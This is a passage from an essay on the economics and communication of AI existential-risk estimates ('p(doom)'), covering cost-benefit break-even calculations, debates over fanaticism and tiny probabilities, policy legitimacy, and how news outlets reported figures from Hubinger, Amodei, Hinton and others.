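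To compare lives with money, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. At that price, 330,000 lives are worth $3.3 trillion. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective March 2026, uses $14.2 million, which raises the total to $4.7 trillion, or about 15% of what the US economy produces in a year. This total leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born.

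The catastrophes in Carlsmith's 5% need not kill anyone. If only half of them killed everyone, and we counted nothing for the rest, the benefit would fall to $2.3 trillion.

### Why the reduction matters more than the level

The case for spending money to reduce a risk depends mainly on how much the spending would reduce it. Spending money to change a 50% risk isn't justified if nobody can change it. Halving a 0.2% risk is worth as much as removing a fiftieth of a 5% risk, because both remove 0.1 percentage points. The level of risk matters mainly because it limits how much a programme can remove.

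A p(doom) also depends on which precautions its author expects people to take. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gave the example of a large asteroid heading for Earth. If we were certain that a mission would divert it, the probability of extinction would be about zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. Similarly, someone may put AI risk at 1% because she expects governments to spend heavily on safety, so her 1% doesn't show that the spending is unnecessary. To decide whether to spend the money, we need her estimates of the risk with and without the spending.

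### What would change the answer

If the programme costs $400 billion, its benefit is almost 12 times its cost. The table shows how far each assumption could move, with the others unchanged, before the programme merely broke even.

| Assumption | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, if the programme removes a fiftieth of it | 5% | 0.43% |
| Share of a 5% risk that the programme removes | 1 in 50 | 1 in 590 |
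| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Chance that the programme backfires and raises the risk by 0.1 points | 0% | 46% |
| Economic benefits that people give up | None | $4.3 trillion |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4%, just below the break-even point in the first row. They could still support the programme if they thought it would remove a thirtieth of the risk.

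The date of the catastrophe also matters, because cost-benefit analysts give less weight to later benefits. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US government has told its agencies to try discount rates of both 3% and 7% a year. If the programme prevents deaths in 2070, its benefit is worth about $1.3 trillion today at 3% but only $240 billion at 7%. The programme therefore passes at 3% and fails at 7%, even with the same estimate of the risk from AI.

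### How much should governments spend?

Shulman and Thornley apply the break-even test to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They choose unfavourable figures for almost everything else. An American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, a 7% annual discount rate reduces it to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. Using today's official value of a life would double the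 benefit.

The 0.1-point reduction is harder to defend. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment clarifies what the number means but isn't evidence for it.

AI safety and governance cost at most $10 billion of the package, compared with about $300 billion for measures against pandemics. On the same unfavourable assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% AI risk over a century, which is about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove only 1/700 of the decade's risk. If we spread the superforecasters' 0.4% evenly over the decades to 2100, it would have to remove about 3% of the decade's risk.

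In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts with a 1% risk of extinction at the end of the next ten years. He assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in his model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

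Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

However, spending 15.8% of GDP fails the break-even test. Jones calculates that removing the whole 1% risk would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP, so removing a third of it is worth about 0.4 years. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP, four times the benefit. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to contain a unit error, so that the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

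Correcting this has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's model gives zero spending for a 0.1% risk and 8.3% of GDP for a 0.5% risk, so the corrected model gives those answers for risks of 1% and 5%. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, his own 1% risk would therefore not justify any spending, but Carlsmith's 5% would still justify spending 8.3% of GDP if it applied to the next decade.

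Jones told Stanford's business school in an interview (Gilson 2026) that people will take economically large actions "even if the probability is 1%". That can still be true if safety spending is more effective than he assumes. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth paying if it lowers the risk by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. On Jones's baseline, the spending would lower the risk by less than half that much. But his baseline also implies that $10 billion would remove only about one part in 9,000 of the risk. A field that has so far received little money may well do better than that with its first $10 billion.

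Jones compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit the disease, or $3,400 each at today's incomes. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 0.3% chance of death is worth $30,000, so giving up $3,400 was worthwhile if it prevented at least a ninth of the deaths. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

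*The Economics of p(doom)* gives an even larger figure. Its model implies that society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid existential risk from AI, even on estimates as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. That figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do. A real programme would remove only part of the risk and would be worth proportionally less.

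These calculations also assume that a misaligned superintelligence would be disastrous for people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones's work for not considering such a system's incentives to help or harm humans. A reader who thinks the system would often leave people alive should use a smaller loss in the calculation, as with the half-fatal version of Carlsmith's catastrophe.

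### The benefits that people would give up

Funding research is cheap compared with slowing AI down, because a delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when:

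(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends on the 1,400 years, and would be 33% if success added only 20 years of life.

The 97% also comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching at all. Waiting a year requires a different calculation, because some people would die that year before they could benefit. If average life expectancy is 40 years and the death rate is constant, as Bostrom assumes in his timing model, 2.5% of people die each year. A year's delay would then be worth it only if it cut a 5% risk to about 2.6% or less. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the delay would be worth it if the risk fell to about 4.3% or less. Assuming a constant death rate therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three.

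In his fuller model, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and waiting achieves little if progress is extremely slow.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, so in his calculation extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought it had "close to zero relevance for policy". Someone who replied accepted that considering only people alive today is not the correct view all things considered, but defended it as one component of a more complete view. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

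Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the value lost to delay in a much more dangerous scenario. Development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A laboratory that first uses all its computing power for safety research, and then resumes development, can cut the risk to 8%. Its customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. But if safety research is less productive than in this scenario, reaching the same level of safety could take years. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection the research provides, which also makes it hard to choose an effectiveness figure for Jones's model.

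### Acting now or learning first

Waiting can also be worthwhile when an estimate is likely to change, like that of the engineer who had seen only ten runs of the machine. Suppose a government puts the risk at 5% and expects that, after a year of research, its estimate has a one in four chance of rising to 17% and a three in four chance of falling to 1%. Weighted by their chances, these average 5%, as coherence requires.

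Suppose also that the programme still removes a fiftieth of the risk but now costs $2 trillion. If the government acts at once, it gains $4.7 trillion, a net benefit of $2.7 trillion. If it waits and its estimate falls to 1%, the programme is worth only $0.9 trillion, so the government will cancel it. If its estimate rises to 17%, the programme is worth $15.9 trillion, a net benefit of $13.9 trillion. The chance of that rise is one in four, so the expected net benefit of waiting is $3.5 trillion, about $0.8 trillion more than that of acting at once.

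This assumes the programme will work just as well next year. If a year's delay cuts its effectiveness by more than a fifth, the government should act now. Economists find a similar trade-off in climate policy. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when we learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when we learn slowly and the climate may soon reach a tipping point.

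Waiting until we know more could mean delaying regulation or delaying the release of AI systems, so the case for waiting can support either side of the AI debate. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in 2024 that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology more slowly if its harms are irreversible. Irreversibility favours early spending on cheap measures, because a government can cancel a research programme that turns out to be unnecessary but can't undo an extinction. Whether it also favours a long halt is less clear, because people who die during the halt permanently lose the benefits of the technology.

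### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

People who distrust these calculations often compare them to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky invented in 2007. In Bostrom's version, published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward. He finally claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. If Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that this is true, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet.

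The mugger wins because he can always promise a bigger reward. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. This reply works if Pascal's credence in the promise falls at least as fast as the reward grows, but it isn't obvious that his credence should always fall that fast.

Pascal is trapped by a principle that philosophers call fanaticism. Under this principle, however large a guaranteed benefit is, any chance above zero of winning a prize is better if the prize is large enough, though still finite. Most people find this absurd, but Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting it has consequences that are even harder to accept.

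One of his arguments uses a series of small trades. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten instead. That seems better. You might then trade that for a chance 99% as large of saving a hundred, and so on. After 2,000 trades, you have about a 1 in 540 million chance of saving an unimaginably large number of people. If each trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is always an improvement overall, then the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, you have to refuse one of the trades, even though each multiplies the number of lives you could save by ten and lowers your chance of saving them by only 1%.

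Wilkinson also considers people who avoid fanaticism by giving less weight to each additional life as the total grows. They may need to know how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing a gamble today. This seems strange, since nothing we do now can affect the ancient Egyptians.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A simpler way to escape the mugger is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Bradley Monton defended the same approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), but his own threshold was far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He thinks people may reasonably ignore such small chances because they live only once and will almost certainly never see such an unlikely outcome.

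Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rational decisions, like engineering, need only limited precision. Nobody can make a bolt exactly 10 millimetres wide, and a bolt within some tolerance works equally well. Similarly, Smith thinks every decision has a probability below which a rational person may ignore an outcome.

It is hard to say how probable a catastrophe must be to justify action, and any precise threshold creates an arbitrary jump. If your threshold is 1 in 10,000, you might pay a fortune to avoid a terrible outcome with a 1 in 9,999 chance, but nothing if the chance were 1 in 10,001.

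Whether a risk seems small enough to ignore can also depend on how finely you describe the outcomes. A 1% risk of dying on a journey might consist of a million different accidents, each with a 1 in 100 million chance. If you ignored each accident separately, you would ignore the whole risk. Repetition causes a similar problem. If a country's factory managers ignore a 1 in a million risk of an explosion on a million occasions, the chance of at least one explosion is 63%.

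One solution is to group similar accidents and occasions before applying the threshold. This requires a rule for grouping them, and people who disagree about the rule will ignore different risks.

### Where the estimates of AI risk fall

The table gives the value of removing a fiftieth of the risk for three estimates from earlier sections, again counting only Americans alive today and without discounting.

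| Estimate | A fiftieth of it | American lives saved in expectation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 330,000 | $4.7 trillion |
| Superforecasters' 0.4% | 1 in 12,500 | 26,400 | $375 billion |
| Thorstad's 0.00002% | 1 in 250 million | 1.3 | $19 million |

Carlsmith's estimate doesn't resemble Pascal's mugging. Even a fiftieth of it is ten times Buffon's threshold, and the $4.7 trillion doesn't depend on counting huge numbers of future people. The superforecasters' 0.4% also justifies spending large sums without counting future people in huge numbers, though a fiftieth of it is slightly below Buffon's threshold. Few people would accept a threshold that high for a risk of killing everyone when airlines and nuclear regulators work to reduce much smaller risks.

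At Thorstad's probability of 0.00002%, removing the entire risk would be worth less than $1 billion. We would have to count about seven trillion lives to justify a $400 billion programme that removes a fiftieth of the risk, so the argument starts to rely on enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. But even a 1% doubt about Thorstad's reasoning can raise a reader's credence to about 0.01%. Removing a fiftieth of a 0.01% risk is worth about $9 billion, nearly enough to pay for the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package.

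Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people who see a very large payoff think of Pascal's wager and forget to check whether the probability is small. Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on vast numbers of future people. They add that an argument based on those people would also require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on everyone alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. They think voters would reject this, so they want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

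The probabilities become tiny again when one person asks whether her own contribution matters. If she pays $4,000 towards the $400 billion programme, she lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100 billion, which is her share of the 0.1-point reduction. Her money does as much good per dollar as everyone else's, so the benefit is still almost 12 times the cost. If everybody ignored their own share because it was small, nobody would fund the programme. A voter in a national election also has a very small chance of changing the outcome, and most people don't regard voting as fanatical.

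### Reasons that the public can inspect

Even if a programme passes the break-even test, a government may not be able to impose it legitimately. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict what people can do must give them reasons, and in Narayanan and Kapoor's view "10%" is not a reason if nobody can show where it came from. They accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find the forecasts useful.

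Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download. The ban would mainly hurt the people and businesses who use such models, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could justify this sacrifice by pointing to a speculative risk. They leave the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk out of their argument because people are using high estimates to call for restrictions, and they argue that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict others.

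They also worry that expected-value reasoning makes drastic policies too easy to defend. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. A politician who stopped it because they believed the risk was 1%, when it was 0.01%, would do enormous harm.

This objection is stronger against bans than against research funding. Taxpayers have to pay for research too, but governments routinely fund work whose value is uncertain, and most of Shulman and Thornley's package is spending. The reasons a government gives also matter. Officials can publish safety test results or the record of an accident, which the public can inspect without trusting anyone's p(doom).

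The burden of proof sometimes falls on the company instead of the regulator. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show that the medicine is safe before anyone may buy it, even though this restricts both the company and its patients. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that we know from experience how medicines harm people. The disagreement would then be about whether powerful AI is similar enough to medicines to need permission in advance.

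### Why uncertainty doesn't favour inaction

Alexander's essay with the alien starship attacks what he calls the safe uncertainty fallacy, the argument that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. It responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander argues that if we really know nothing about a danger, we have no more reason to think it small than large.

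Government agencies can make a similar mistake. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped calculating the monetary value of lives saved by new rules on two air pollutants. The agency said its earlier valuations were too uncertain. But leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit calculation counts it as zero, which is unlikely to be the best estimate.

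Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in this simple form, because they don't claim that uncertainty makes AI safe. But they claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. Another commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of this if such forecasts are so unreliable. A policy of leaving AI development alone also depends on a judgement about the risk, even if nobody writes down a probability.

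They argue that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Some of Shulman and Thornley's measures against pandemics meet this standard. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The measures cost less than that, so they would pay for themselves even if engineered viruses could never threaten civilisation.

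Measures like this are harder to find for AI. Better computer security would qualify, because it also stops ordinary criminals, and so would research that makes AI products more reliable. But research on how to stop an AI system from taking over the world may have no other use. The reader who challenged Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful on balance if the risk is high, which is a different requirement from being helpful even if the risk is negligible. Fire insurance is a waste of money for a house that can't burn down. Similarly, a government that insisted on policies that help even at negligible risk could never adopt one whose only benefit is protection against an AI catastrophe.

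## What do people learn from a published figure?

Most people see only a single number in a news story, often labeled p(doom), and never see Carlsmith's six premises or a cost-benefit calculation.

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term p(doom) in May 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. A year later he warned readers not to get their p(doom) from an organisation that wanted donations to save the world, by which he meant the institute now called MIRI. AI researchers were using the term in written debates by late 2021. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, when Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, began to warn the public about AI. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records.

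The meaning of p(doom) has shifted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined it as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Fifteen months later, Scribner wrote in Axios that some people also count the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Scribner asked whether p(doom) can "be prevented", which makes sense only if the term now means the catastrophe itself rather than its probability.

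Scribner lists some of the best-known estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Musk has said around 20%, Amodei 10–25% and Hinton 10–20%. Yann LeCun calls any number a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The list gives no dates and specifies the event only for Amodei's estimate, as "a catastrophic outcome".

### Five estimates and their missing details

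The table shows how much a reader can learn about five estimates from how people usually quote them. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's estimate in his own words. Amodei's comes from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Hinton's from Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* and Musk's from *Behind the Curtain*. The fifth comes from *In partial defence of p(doom)*, an essay whose author is much more worried than the other four.

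| Estimate | Event | By when | Only if advanced AI arrives? | Policy assumed | Allows for other people's views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Apparently not | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hinton, 10–20% | AI takes over | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
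| Musk, up to 20% | AI destroys the world | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *In partial defence of p(doom)*, about 80% | AI causes human extinction | Not stated | No | Includes a chance that the US government intervenes | Not stated |

Amodei gave his 25% when an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he really hated. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, he was more focused on the 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The two add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which AI turns out mildly harmful or disappointing. He was probably speaking loosely, but as a result nobody can tell how bad an outcome has to be to count towards the 25%.

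Journalists gave different accounts of what Amodei's 25% meant. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while TechRadar thought Amodei also meant serious misuse of AI and threats to "societal systems". Windows Central put the figure in a headline about job losses, although the article discussed the chance of "AI dooming us all".

Reporters have also attached Hinton's number to different events. Fortune reports it as a 10–20% chance that "these things will take over". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) applies the same range to human extinction, although people might survive a takeover. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years.

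Hinton keeps warning people not to rely on these numbers. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes a March 2023 interview in which CBS asked him for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". He has since told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". He seems confident only that the chance is more than 1% and less than 99%. His 10–20% estimate also allows for the views of people less worried than he is, but he explained that in a separate interview, so most people who hear the number won't know it.

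A careful person can give different probabilities for different bad outcomes. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but about 20% for an AI takeover. An interviewer could reasonably have reported either figure as his p(doom).

A figure can also change a lot depending on what it assumes. In 2023, Bengio gave about a 20% chance of catastrophe, based partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. If nearly all the danger comes from such AI, his estimate implies about a 40% chance of catastrophe in a world where it arrives within that decade. A reader who thought the 20% already assumed human-level AI, and multiplied it by 50% again, would get 10%, half of Bengio's estimate.

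The assumption about policy is the easiest to miss. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on a podcast that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". Axios reports in *Behind the Curtain* that he expects humanity to rally as the danger grows. His optimism therefore depends on other people becoming alarmed, and it becomes a little less justified if a listener relaxes because of it.

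*In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a 20% chance of survival, mostly because the US government might stop everyone from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. If the government were certain to do nothing, the author's estimate of the risk would rise from 80% to nearly 100%. Someone else might also put the risk at 80%, but because they think alignment is hard but not hopeless, and they would have much less reason to care what the government does.

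### The same number and opposite decisions

Suppose Nadia and George both put the risk of extinction from superintelligence at 20%. Nadia thinks superintelligence would have an 80% chance of killing everyone, but she expects a treaty and puts the chance that anyone will build it at only 25%. George is certain that someone will build it and thinks it would have a 20% chance of killing everyone.

A permanent, effective ban would remove the 20% risk that both of them estimate. But Nadia would give up only a 5% chance of a safe superintelligence (25% × 20%), while George would give up an 80% chance. He might reasonably oppose a ban that she considers obviously right. If the treaty negotiations collapsed and Nadia concluded that someone was certain to build superintelligence, her risk estimate would rise to 80%, while his would stay at 20%.

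George and Nadia might also disagree about what would cause the deaths. If George mainly fears terrorists who use AI to design a virus, he'll want strict limits on who can use powerful systems. Those limits won't reassure Nadia much if she fears systems with goals of their own, because such a system could be dangerous even when only its developer has access to it.

### Hubinger's number in the news

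Hubinger's estimate was clearer than most. He named the event, gave a time frame and said the view was his own. In a follow-up quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he added that current models pose a "low" risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The first post had more than 10 million views. The coverage is a useful test of how much of a fairly precise statement survives in news reports.

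The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", the same mistake Shendruk made. The article itself has the period right. The summary probably combined Hubinger's 10% with a date from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had prompted Hubinger's post. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall in the first four years.

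Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" in Hubinger's post and added the condition "without proper safeguards". If there were an even chance of proper safeguards, and they removed the risk completely, Maxwell's version would imply an overall probability of 5%.

Readers can also easily mistake a lower bound for an estimate. Hubinger's ">10%" is compatible with 11% or 60%. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* says the numbers "sounded precise" and then asks how software would kill 8.3 billion people. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Hubinger's number can't meet that standard by itself, but a biologist could at least check parts of a description of how the catastrophe would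 happen.

Some outlets were more careful. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that Anthropic had not officially given human extinction a 10% probability. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* used a comparison familiar to American readers, saying the odds were just below those of the Jets, a football team, reaching the 2026 playoffs. That is a good way to show that 10% events happen, but it leaves out the stakes, which are why people care about this risk.

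Many people paid more attention to Hubinger's motives than to his estimate. Axios reported that his post was widely seen as a communications blunder or as "fear marketing". It came shortly before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be marketing. Others suspected the large companies of wanting regulation that would keep out new competitors. Coxon denied that it was a stunt and said that executives express more fear in private than in the press.

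The suspicion that the 10% figure is marketing isn't foolish. It repeats Tyler's complaint from 2010, with more money now involved. A statement is evidence only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false, and outsiders can't easily tell what an Anthropic employee would say if he thought the risk was 1%. Hubinger went on to say that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to", which is harder to explain as marketing. An investor or a regulator can ask the company for such a plan without taking a view on the 10%.

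### An optimist at 15%

People also disagree about whether a given probability is large. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that this bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. Carlsmith had called a risk of 5%, a third of Khan's, "disturbingly substantive".

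Khan may have understood the number. If the other figures she had heard were 50% and 90%, 15% did make her an optimist by comparison. But listeners will think she isn't worried if they know only the word "optimist", and may think she is terrified if they know only the 15%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that using very small or very large numbers properly in a decision takes a lot of quantitative training, and that most people sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small". They think policymakers constantly turn experts' precise-looking numbers back into the vague fears the experts started with. They would rather "cut the charade". They strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk but praise it for being blunt. The statement calls for treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it contains no probability.

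Khan's remark is a single anecdote. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates is better evidence that many people have no firm sense of these probabilities, because the graduates' median answer fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the format changed.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem, though. Hinton refused to give a number in March 2023, and within days people were sharing articles quoting his phrase "not inconceivable", often without the question or the laugh. American intelligence analysts and climate scientists define "unlikely" differently. Khan bewildered experts by giving a figure of 15%. If she had said only that she was optimistic but saw some risk, nobody would have discovered that "some risk" meant 15%.

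### Should people ask for p(doom) at all?

Some of the strongest objections come from people who are very worried about AI. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom) instead. The person who posted the thread had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less invented the concept. A commenter blamed him for it anyway, because his essay *Death with Dignity* had described the odds of success as remote. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about improving the odds and never gave an absolute number.

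Two of his objections concern missing information. He wants to know the probability of doom given a particular course of action, and he points out that people who give the same number may have "wildly different models", as Nadia and George do. A speaker can meet both objections by giving a probability for a stated course of action and explaining the model behind it.

He also objects to the number itself. He argues that most people can't express such a probability meaningfully because they have had no training in calibration. Even a trained person's intuition may be very rough, and forcing it into a number may "do violence" to her thinking. Yudkowsky says he doesn't make his own mind work in those terms.

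One commenter wondered why numbers should make thinking harder, since they also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. This is a fair challenge, because a person who can't tell 10% from 30% doesn't gain any knowledge by saying "quite worried" instead. Another commenter compared the number to the concluding sentence of an essay, which summarises what someone thinks but isn't enough to reconstruct the essay. On this view, people may give numbers freely, so long as nobody uses them in calculations that the underlying reasoning can't support.

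When an interviewer asked Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, for his p(doom), he refused to give one. He said that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

Yudkowsky's last complaint is that people use p(doom) to place one another socially, like "some sort of weird astrological sign". Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most other things, say that a high figure has become a way to show identity and commitment to the cause within the AI safety community. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread said that, as a result, people with low numbers tell each other to ignore anyone with a high number, and people with high numbers do the same to those with low ones. Nobody in this dispute measures how common this is. But if a group rewards its members for high numbers, a high number from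 one of them is weaker evidence about AI, and the same is true of low numbers in a group that rewards those.

Instead of asking for p(doom), Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answers would immediately show how Nadia and George differ, since she would probably name a treaty, while he might settle for strict safety tests. One commenter ended an argument about free speech with a similar change of subject. He and his opponent could not agree on the principle, but they quickly agreed once he described the rules he wanted for social media.

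Other commenters found the question confusing. They asked whose policy it meant, since a regulator in Washington and a United Nations treaty can do different things. Several measures might also be enough together even if none is enough alone. And no policy brings the risk to zero, so the answer depends on whether "prevent" means reducing it to 10% or to 0.1%. One commenter compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years, and thought it would be more useful to ask which policies best support peace, and how. In the same discussion, someone who constantly works with plain numbers defended them, but that person mostly estimates the chance of a bad outcome given a particular level of misalignment and a particular response to it.

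The question about policy is a better way to learn what someone wants done, but it is much harder to answer, and a reporter with thirty seconds is unlikely to get a useful reply. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that asking for a probability is cruder but good enough to start a conversation. For example, its author might ask someone who works on advanced AI at a leading company. If the person says 80%, the two can skip the case for worrying and discuss what someone in that job should do. If the person says less than 1%, the author concludes that they probably haven't encountered the arguments, or are "maybe dumb in some ways".

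That last inference is a mistake. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had months to consider AI extinction and still had a median of 0.38%, and Thorstad reached one in five million after studying Carlsmith's report closely enough to review it. Treating a low number as proof of ignorance also sorts people in the way Yudkowsky complains about. The essay's recommendation to follow the number with "why?" is better, because the answer will show whether the person knows the arguments. Even this defender of the term doesn't think it is worth spreading to people who haven't heard it.

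### What a bare number does convey

A person who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% at least tells you that she doesn't dismiss the risk. This is useful to know because many people who work on AI are cheerful in conversation and don't mention that they think it might kill everyone. You would learn less from "the risk is high", since people say that about many dangers they expect to survive.

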